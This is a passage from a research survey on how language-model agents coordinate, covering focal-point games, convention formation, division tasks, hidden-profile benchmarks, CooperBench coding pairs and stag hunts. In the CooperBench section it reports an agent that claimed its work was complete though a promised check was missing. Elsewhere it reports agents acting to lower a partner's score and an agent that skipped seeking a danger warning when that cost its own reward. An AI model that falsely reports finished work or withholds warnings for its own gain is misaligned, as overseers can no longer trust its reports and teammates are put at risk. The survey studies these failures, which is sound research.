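The models match or beat people almost everywhere in the table, but they agree nearly as much when they have no reason to. In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when picking freely and 2.18 when trying to match, while the Llama models scored 2.21 and 2.50. About 80% of the Llama models' agreement above chance was therefore already present when they picked freely, compared with 17% for people. A high score in the last column is useful if the partner is a similar model, but it is weak evidence that the model was trying to predict its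 partner's choice.

People did much better than the models on some questions about familiar things. When trying to match, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People favoured Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When the options were prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when picking freely.

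Taking the first option makes some sense, because it would be a good focal point if both players saw the same list, and the instructions did not mention that the order might differ. Models often explained the choice by predicting that another language model would do the same. Shuffling the lists made this prediction useless, but it did not show that the models had failed to think about a partner. Telling the models about the shuffling would have made the test fairer.

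Three option orders are also rather few. A model that always chose the first option would give at most three different answers over its 90 runs. With five options, it would score at least 1.6 even if it ignored what the options meant.

### More reasoning, or a hint about culture

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, between low, medium and high. More reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway.

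Longer reasoning can also produce too many clues. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly settled on 2000. Many models preferred 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the prompt mentioned Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B with high reasoning effort often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. Each answer has a reason, but a partner needs to find the same reason and give it the same weight.

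A prompt about culture helped much more. It described the model and its human partner as coming from Nottingham, and instructed the model to choose what the two of them would like as people from that city. With this prompt, a mixed group of seven models matched or surpassed people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, nearly all answers became Saturday night, and the score reached 4.74.

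The culture prompt changed the partner from a language model to a person and added advice on how to choose, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The prompt also raised agreement among models that were only picking. In Amsterdam, the Qwen models given this prompt scored 2.98 when picking and 2.80 when coordinating. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from narrowing what the models pick, which helps them coordinate as long as every agent gets the same prompt.

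Another prompt recommended choosing the option most different from the rest. On the question about places, it led models to choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. They scored 2.86 when coordinating, close to people's 2.88. But people mostly chose Florida, so a person and a model would still usually have chosen different places.

### Relatives and strangers

Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate better because their answers vary less. Two models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods, so their most common answers tend to match.

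Models that coordinate well with their own copies may still coordinate badly in a mixed group. Suppose that copies of one model choose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Two copies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Copies of a second model have the opposite habit, so they also match 82% of the time. A mixed pair matches with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 if both chose by tossing a coin, and this failure would not appear in tests that pair each model only with its own copies.

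The experiment contains evidence of such clashes. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people did clearly better than the models at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. When the team mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the mixture scored 0.87 lower than people alone in the Nottingham coordination task, or about 1.3 instead of 2.2. If half of the answers came from each source, a quarter of random pairs would be two people, a quarter two copies of the model, and half one of each. Even if the copies agreed with each other no more than chance, the mixed pairs could have scored only about 1.0, the same as two players choosing at random.

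Hammond and colleagues trained American and Indian driving models that failed in 31 of 40 scenes, an extreme case of the same problem. In each scene, an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the picture in writing, and each driving model then chose a simple action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A scene counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

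Pairs without the fine-tuning failed only twice. They had no way to agree on a side either, but they rarely needed one because both drivers came from the same model and shared its default. Fine-tuning removed this advantage, but it might also have made the models worse drivers in general, and the reported comparison cannot rule that out. Pairing two American drivers, and then two Indian ones, would separate the two effects. If those pairs rarely failed, the clash of rules would explain nearly all of the 31 failures.

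A deliberately built clash is also useful for testing remedies, because the experimenter knows its cause. Researchers could check whether a driver changes course after seeing the other move the wrong way, or whether it helps to tell each driver where the other trained. Hammond and colleagues describe the experiment as a simple illustration that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. To estimate how often such clashes arise, researchers would have to pair unmodified models from different developers on many ordinary tasks.

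### Names that spread through a population

Agents that meet repeatedly can build a convention from experience. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a naming game. Their program repeatedly drew two agents from a population of 24, all copies of one model. Each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a population.

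Every population settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so by about round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

The agents needed very little insight into their partners to do this. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a first success and switched 97.3% of the time after a first failure. A fixed pair would do badly with this rule. If one agent said Q and the other M, both would usually switch, so they would match on the next attempt only about 5% of the time. Random pairing solves the problem because an agent that has just switched usually meets a new partner, and a letter that becomes slightly more common succeeds more often.

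In their first encounter, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Yet all 40 populations ended up with M, so luck alone does not determine which letter wins. The preference appeared only once the agents had some history. An agent that had said M, then Q, and failed both times chose M next with probability 0.85, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next with probability only 0.45. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias. Testing single agents without any history would not have detected it.

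They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority that always used the other.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
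| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Experiments with people support a threshold of around 25%, but for language models the threshold depends on the model and on which letter the population already uses. Each figure for the models comes from ten runs or fewer.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that such behaviour looks the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats what it has read about an experiment. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, accepts that contamination is an important problem but maintains that it does not explain their results. The team's best evidence is a version of the experiment with random six-character strings instead of letters. Populations still converged,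 and still favoured one string over the other, although no model can have read which of two random strings wins. But models may have read that repeating a successful name is a good way to play, and new strings do not remove that knowledge.

Ashery and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent, choosing a letter they expected would lose them points in order to lower the partner's score. Both players always gain or lose the same amount in this game, so selfishness cannot explain the choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, a similar confusion could easily be mistaken for a selfish strategy.

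Each of these populations consisted of a single model. In the game with ten letters, different models favoured different letters, so the members of a mixed population would start with conflicting preferences. They might still converge, since they can learn from failure, but the experiment does not show how long that would take or which model's preferred letter they would adopt.

### When the agents must choose differently

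Sometimes agents succeed only by doing different things, as with the dropped phone call. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) uses the simplest example, the XOR game. Two players choose between two actions, and both get 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they are the same. Identical agents that see the same thing and never act at random will always fail.

Randomness helps only up to a point. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for *N* agents that choose among *K* options independently and with the same probabilities:

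highest probability that all choose differently = (1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

Two identical agents choosing independently between two options will pick different ones at most half the time. Five such agents dividing five jobs will cover them all less than 4% of the time. Agents reach these limits by choosing every option with equal probability, which also minimizes the chance that they all choose the same one. That chance can be as high as 1 under other strategies, so being identical is a much bigger obstacle to dividing work than to agreeing.

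Agents can overcome the limit if something distinguishes them. In one method, two agents each draw a random number and show it to the other, and the agent with the larger number goes first. If the numbers are ten bits long, the agents tie about once in a thousand attempts. A fixed difference, such as the labels "agent 1" and "agent 2", works without an exchange if both agents use it the same way.

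*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* tested 13 models on both kinds of task. It told each model that the other player was running the same model, and it rotated the labels of the actions so that a preference for the first label would not count as coordination. A score of 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and −1 is the worst possible result. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 when they had to match and below −0.5 when they had to differ. In a two-option game that pays 1 or 0, a score below −0.5 means that the copies chose differently less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

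A strong preference for one option can produce both results. The copies that choose A 90% of the time match in 82% of games and differ in 18%. These models were told that their partner was identical, so they should have recognized that a strong preference is harmful in the second task, but they evidently did not use this information.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when two copies had to choose different options. Identical players with nothing to tell them apart could not do this reliably in a game with two equal options, so the copies must have used some difference between them, most likely their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. Using these labels takes good reasoning, because each copy has to infer that the label matters and that its partner will infer the same. Repeating the game without player numbers would show whether the model relied on them.

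Some models fail to coordinate even when they are given different labels. Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a test in which a team must collect every object in a scene within a fixed number of steps. In one version, exactly one agent must reach for each object, and in another, all agents must reach for it together. The team passes or fails as a whole. With randomness switched off, two copies of the same model that had to divide eight balls failed every time, even when one was called Leader and the other Follower. They reached for the same ball and, after detecting the collision, made the same correction.

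Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice raised success at dividing the balls, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. When the agents had to choose the same ball, the predictions were more than 90% accurate, but the agents could do that task without them. Yuan and colleagues instead asked each agent to work out whether the task required joining or dividing, derive a division for the whole team, and take the part that matched its role. This raised the overall success rate to 99.6%, from 71.1% with partner prediction. The instructions act as a convention because every agent receives the same procedure. An agent whose developer used a different procedure might divide the balls differently.

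### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) adapts the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and can grab the left one, grab the right one, release what they hold, or wait. If everyone grabs the left fork at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. The prompt gives all of them the same goals of avoiding such deadlocks, eating as many meals as possible as a group, and sharing the meals fairly.

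| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Group meals per step when all act at once | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

Every model deadlocked more often than random actions did, although the difference for GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. The first three models still fed the group about 50% better than random actions did, so a deadlock at some point did not ruin the whole game. Claude's failures when taking turns came instead from its philosophers waiting too much, because games that ran out of time counted as deadlocks.

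Short additions to the prompt stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from deadlocking. One told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, so one of them gets no fork and another fork stays free. Deadlocks fell from 90% to 0%, and the group ate 0.73 meals per step. Telling the philosophers to wait a turn or two occasionally also ended the deadlocks, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step.

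With a third prompt, the models had to predict what their neighbours would do, and deadlocks fell to 5%. But the prompt also advised waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, and that advice alone might have caused the drop. The result therefore doesn't establish that reasoning about others helped. A better test would ask for the prediction without advising the models how to act on it.

### Shared habits or reasoning about a partner

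Shared background is a legitimate way to coordinate. People rely on it when they choose to meet at Grand Central Station without communicating. But a model that coordinates by habit stops succeeding when the partner or the task changes, while one that reasons about its partner has some chance of adjusting. The following controls help distinguish habit from reasoning.

| Change to the test | Expected result with shared habits | Expected result with reasoning about the partner |
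|---|---|---|
| Ask for a free choice first | Similar agreement with and without the goal of matching | Much more agreement when matching is the goal |
| Make the most popular option differ from the odd one out | The popular option in every condition | A move to the odd one out if it is easier to agree on |
| Describe the partner as a copy, another developer's model or a person | The same answer for all three | Different answers where the partners' likely choices differ |
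| Reward different choices, without roles | Frequent collisions | Choices spread evenly over the options |
| Reward different choices, with roles | Little improvement | Nearly perfect division |

All of these tests should list the options in a random order drawn separately for each player, and the prompt should mention this. They should also include pairs of models from different developers, though results from these pairs alone cannot separate the explanations. A mixed pair may fail to coordinate because both models follow habits, or because both reason well from different ideas of what stands out.

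Each study so far has used only some of these controls. Aharon and colleagues included free choices, and their results suggest that the models chose mostly by habit. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* compared tasks that required matching with tasks that required differing. The weaker open models again seemed to choose by habit, while GPT-5.6 Luna did not. But the study told every model that its partner was a copy, so it cannot show whether that information affected their choices.

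The question about times of the week would suit a fuller test. An experimenter could leave out all advice about culture and vary only the partner, pairing the model with either a copy of itself or a person from Nottingham. A model that has already learned what people there would say should choose Saturday night with the person, even if it would choose something else with its copy.

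## Language-model teams that can talk

Most of the failures in the last section happened between agents that could not send each other messages. An obvious objection is that real teams of agents can. If agents can talk freely, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, and because they share a goal, the announcer has no reason to lie, as Hammond and colleagues note. For example, the rule about left and right forks that ended Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlocks is short enough for one philosopher to announce to the other four.

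The objection assumes that somebody already knows a good plan and that the others can carry it out once they hear it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe three requirements for successful communication: the message must contain enough information, the sender must pick out what matters, and the receiver must use the message correctly.

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it has seen, so exchanging these estimates tells them nothing, even though the estimates are correct. The agents can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. In a longer version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities with a Bayesian formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing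 on the facts gave it in all 60.

Choosing what to send is harder when the sender doesn't know what the receiver needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry matters. With 64 entries, naming the right one takes 6 bits and answering takes 1, but a sender who isn't told which entry matters needs about 64 bits to cover them all. When messages were limited to 64 tokens in total (the word fragments that models read and write), teams of Qwen models that asked first were right in 100 of 100 cases, compared with 74 for teams that sent table entries without being asked. A more compact code removed this advantage because the whole table then fitted into one message.

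Asking first works only if the agent asks, and a small Gemma model left the question out in 32 of 50 exchanges. Its teams did slightly worse than teams that sent entries unasked. Chu and Shen also gave the same models all the facts directly, which separates failures of communication from failures to understand the task.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups since Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985. In this task, every member of a group knows some of the facts, and only one member knows each of the others. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. Nobody knows beforehand which of their facts are private.

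Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use an example in which four village leaders choose where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill. They also know that the two towns are ready to receive people, while the school at North Hill lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each leader has one further fact:

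- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a massive fire has blocked the truck

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which looked like the worst choice.

Human groups often get such tasks wrong. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent far more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

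Part of this bias would arise even if people chose what to mention at random. Suppose each of four members holds one private fact and mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a private fact comes up only 30% of the time. The chance that all four private facts come up is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to test language models. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments with people, and generated the rest with GPT-4.1. They also gave the three tasks they wrote to 24 groups of four people. The table shows the average share of members who chose the right answer.

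| Group | Before talking | After talking | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Talking closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. The last column is a good control for difficulty, since it shows how often a single agent solves the same tasks when it has all the facts. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely with one member's share. They applied this filter before any discussion, so they did not select tasks on which talking fails.

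A model's ability to solve the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time when given all the facts, but its groups were right 67% of the time after discussion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than when given all the facts. These models date from 2025, so the exact scores may not apply to current ones.

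If the free-channel objection were right, the agents should have done much better, since they could share facts without penalty and every task had an answer they could all recognise. In the weaker groups, one agent suggested the option that the shared facts favoured, and others replied with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". They behaved like a team in which one member announces a plan and the rest follow, which is the wrong approach to these tasks.

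Li and colleagues tried several changes with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy rose with more discussion up to 15 rounds, where it reached 23%, but fell to 13% with 20 rounds. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. The standard prompt asked for only one or two sentences per message, which discourages an agent from listing all its information. But each leader in the evacuation example has only eight facts, so 15 rounds should be enough to share them.

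They then used 18 tasks to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with a separate agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent lists all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

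The last row shows that the models could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the conversation. Listing everything works well with eight short facts but would be impractical for agents that have each read thousands of pages.

The third procedure is a more realistic remedy. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the evidence and votes. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because free discussion went unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on them but 55.0% on the whole benchmark, and a smaller version scored 4.3% and 39.4%. Testing the remedy on all 65 tasks would give a better estimate.

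Babu and colleagues use a controller to steer the discussion. After each message, every agent estimates how likely each answer is. The controller checks whether the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then has an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

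Across 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed speaking orders and unstructured discussion. It sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent had all the facts, so that baseline is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit. The method's statistical guarantee covers only how much each step improves a score for the discussion, not whether the final answer is right. To check a proposed step, the system has to simulate the alternatives, which adds considerable computation to the discussion.

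Training can help too. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared trained groups with independent agents that each had the shared facts and one member's private facts. It used a demanding standard, the chance that at least one of the independent agents would be right when their total cost matched the group's. The untrained group fell 0.15 short of this standard. Every trained generation exceeded it, even though it was about 0.65 and a single agent was right less than 18% of the time. The trained groups must therefore have been pooling facts. Their measured accuracy is probably too high, because the same tasks helped to select the models during training.

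An agent may also fail to share information because it has no incentive to find it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a game in which an agent can give up some of its own reward to discover a danger that threatens another agent. One version varied the agent's share of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never sought the information when doing so would slightly reduce its own net reward, and always did when it would slightly increase it. An observer who saw only that no warning arrived could mistake this for the failure in HiddenBench, but a prompt to share more facts would not give the agent a reason to look for them.

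### Two programmers and one program

HiddenBench ends with a vote, but many real teams have to build something together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks of this kind, drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds one feature to the same program, and the two features usually require changes to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to make sure the features were compatible.

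| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The single agent is a good control for how hard the programming is, but it also has the advantages of reading both descriptions and working on one copy, so it has nothing to merge. The difference between the columns therefore combines the effects of divided information, separate copies and poor teamwork.

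Even so, the comparison is a strong test of the objection. The rules let agents divide the work however they liked, so one could have sent its description to the other and made no changes itself. Its partner would then have faced nearly the same task as the single agent, so GPT-5 pairs using this plan should have passed about 48% of the tasks. Actual pairs passed 28%. They could message each other freely, but they mostly didn't use the plan. Each agent had been asked to get its own feature into the program, which may have discouraged it from handing the work over.

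Pairs that could exchange messages had fewer conflicts when their changes were merged but, surprisingly, were not significantly more successful than pairs that could not. Some models spent as much as 20% of their steps on communication. Avoiding edits to the same lines is easier than writing code that works with a partner's, because two changes can merge cleanly and still rest on incompatible assumptions.

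Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why the pairs had failed:

- In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner were not doing it.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent never answered a direct question.

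By this count, about three quarters of the failures happened even though the agents had exchanged the necessary messages. The percentages are approximate because fifty runs are a small sample and assigning causes takes judgement. The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the visible symptoms of all the failures. The most common were both agents doing the same work (33%) and incompatible designs (30%).

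Successful pairs made more specific agreements. One agent said it would edit lines 68 to 84, and the other promised to start its own changes after line 84. In another pair, an agent offered two complete ways to divide the work and asked its partner to pick one. This is close to what the objection recommends, but the agents rarely did it without being told to.

Adding agents lowered success on 46 tasks from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan physical tasks together, shows a smaller decline, from an average of 49% with two agents to 43% with four. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable as teams grew. Combining the agents' information in one place improved coordination.

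### Appointing a leader

Later runs of CooperBench test the objection more directly. In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. A single agent passed 56% of the tasks. Two equal partners who could share code changes through Git, a standard tool for this, passed 51%. A team of a lead agent and one other passed 61%. The lead combined both agents' changes, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad.

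Putting one agent in charge helps, but the team also relied on its task list and scratchpad. In smaller runs of about 50 tasks, the full team passed 62%. With the lead still in charge, it passed 42% without the task list and 33% without the scratchpad. The typical team also took longer than the single agent, at 4 minutes 23 seconds compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds, because the lead spent more than two minutes putting the pieces together after its teammate had finished.

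Sharing code created a new way to fail. In 32% of the equal pairs, the agents submitted identical changes because, according to CooperBench, they had copied each other's work and ended up with only one of the two features. When pairs or teams failed, the combined program usually could not run the tests, so the main difficulty was joining the pieces rather than writing them.

CooperBench's follow-up, *CooperAgents* (2026), suggests that agents do better when they work in turn. On 14 tasks with closely connected features, agents passed 8 when one finished its part and handed it over with a written agreement about how the parts should fit. A single agent passed 5, and agents working at the same time without such agreements passed 2. With so few tasks, the difference between 8 and 5 could easily be chance. But handing over finished work has a clear advantage, because the second agent can read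 what the first did instead of relying on a promise.

Rules can help in a similar way if the software enforces them. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let teams of coding agents turn repeated mistakes into rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others depend on. They then gave the rules to new agents on a new project. The agents' programs passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when the agents could read the rules, and 41% when the software also enforced them, which made them harder to ignore.

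Du and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent passed 26, ordinary pairs passed fewer, and pairs using Relic passed 28. The researchers excluded 183 tasks, more than a quarter of the full benchmark, as broken. If no agent can pass the broken tasks, those tasks lower the scores of single agents and pairs alike, so they cannot explain why pairs did worse.

### A world with many kinds of joint task

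While CooperBench tests one kind of work, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents alem, a survival game in which agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. The agents can broadcast messages and keep private notes.

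The 13 language models earned only about 6% of the available reward on average. The table shows what happened to two of them when Tessera and colleagues removed the messages at the hardest setting. Each score is a percentage of the maximum reward for that type of task.

| Model | Joint tasks, with messages | Joint tasks, without | Other tasks, with messages | Other tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
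| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

This is better evidence for the objection than CooperBench provides. Messages more than doubled both models' scores on joint tasks but had little effect on other tasks, so the agents were evidently using messages to coordinate. Nearly three quarters of Gemini's messages contained instructions. But even with messages, the best model earned less than a fifth of the reward for joint tasks.

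Some of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of surviving and finding materials. A comparison with a single agent confirmed that performance drops when several agents have to work together, but the joint tasks and the other tasks are not equally hard, so the difference between their scores does not directly measure how much coordination lowers performance. Comparing models is more informative, and shows that being good at the game was not enough to do well on joint tasks. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score on other tasks, at 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% on joint ones, less than several smaller models.

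By default, each agent in Alem earns its own rewards, and only agents that take part in a joint task receive its bonus, so Alem is not a pure common-interest game. Some joint tasks give no reward unless enough agents act together. Others are assurance games, in which an agent that settles for the smaller reward it can earn alone may only be avoiding the risk that the others won't join.

### Messages in the stag hunt

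Stag hunts with messages raise the same difficulty in a simpler setting. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which four language models hunted stag together in 0% of rounds without messages and 96.7% when each could first broadcast one word. In the paper's own version, every player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag without everyone else gets 0. A player who hunts hare always gets 3 and so gains nothing by misleading the others, which makes a promise to hunt stag fairly believable.

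Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, found that ten copies of a small Qwen model reached the good outcome in a stag hunt without exchanging any messages. A high score in a stag hunt with messages is therefore hard to attribute to the messages unless the same models have also played without them.

El Mir and colleagues limited which messages each player could see. They explained the limits to the players in some games but not in others. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

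| Messages a player could see | Limits explained | Limits not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's, except for the central player | 0% | 80% |

The players received the same messages in both columns, so missing information cannot explain the collapse. The researchers suggest that players who knew about the limits began to worry about the other players they could not hear. The prompts in the last column also left out the number of players. This may have made the game look simpler, which could be why cooperation was higher in that column even when everyone could see every message.

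Such doubts can be self-fulfilling. When the limits were explained and players heard two neighbours, each player hunted stag 35% of the time. If they decided independently, the chance that all three of a player's partners would hunt stag was about 4%, far below the 30% needed for hunting stag to be worthwhile. Hunting hare was then sensible, although everyone would have preferred the stag.

As in the minimum-effort game, paying everyone the group's average would show how much of this comes from fear of losing alone. If a player expects the other three to either all hunt stag or all hunt hare, stag is worthwhile under the original payoffs when the chance of all three hunting stag is at least 30%. With averaged payoffs, the chance would only need to be 7.5%. Players who still chose hare would be extremely pessimistic about their partners or confused about the game.

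El Mir and colleagues also tested corrupted messages by including a player who always promised to hunt stag and then hunted hare. This made group success impossible, so the score of 0% does not measure the other players' ability to coordinate. Nearly all of those players hunted stag in the first round, but only 43% did in the second, after they had seen the broken promise.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) separates choices from outcomes more carefully. In one of its games, at least three of five players had to hunt stag to succeed. The players announced their choices in turn, and a program secretly reversed the choices of some of them. As the number of affected players rose from one to four, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. The success rate based on the players' original choices fell only to 78%. Most of the drop therefore came from the program's reversals,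 but an evaluator who looked only at the outcomes would have blamed the models.

### How far the objection survives

The objection holds when the agents know their options and only need to settle on one. The one-word broadcast in the stag hunt worked very well, even though that game carries a risk that pure common-interest games don't. So an evaluator who tests whether agents can choose the same option without communicating should not assume that the result applies to agents that can talk.

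Communication fails when the team has to discover the plan or combine work that is still changing. In HiddenBench, an early announcement can lead everyone to the wrong answer. In CooperBench, agents announced sensible plans and then ignored their partner's or broke their own. A team that can talk freely has the means to solve these problems, but the agents have to recognise when they need to ask a question, hand over a task or check a promise.

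Most of the successful remedies came from developers, who told agents to exchange doubts before voting, appointed a leader or used software to enforce the rules. A company can do this for its own team, but agents from different companies may have different procedures or none. Tessera and colleagues tested one team of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. It scored almost exactly the average of what the three models earned in teams of their own kind, so mixing them did no apparent harm but did not bring the team up to the strongest model's level. All the scores were low, so the result is weak evidence about teams that depend on elaborate procedures.

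The remaining problem may also shrink as models improve. On CooperBench, equal pairs trailed a single agent by 20 percentage points with GPT-5 and by about 5 with GPT-5.5. But the GPT-5.5 pairs could also share code through Git, so better tools may explain part of the change. Testing newer models in the original set-up, where agents worked on separate copies of the code and could share only messages, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

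## Studies that test the same agents in both classes of game

If agents that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma were also good at coordinating, evaluators could skip the coordination games. Checking this requires testing the same agents in both classes of game, which few studies have done. Almost none of the games in those studies give all players identical payoffs. The results also seem to conflict. Two comparisons of language models suggest that behaviour in social dilemmas does little to predict coordination, but another study found that scores in economic games predict how well teams of models do scientific work.

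### Cooperation rates and coordination scores

Affonso tested 25 models in ten games, mostly social dilemmas, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In six coordination games, the same models all scored between 0.62 and 0.85. The contrast was clearest among OpenAI's eight models, whose cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, while the standard deviation of their coordination scores was only 2% of the average. These coordination scores varied so little that cooperation rates could not have predicted much about them.

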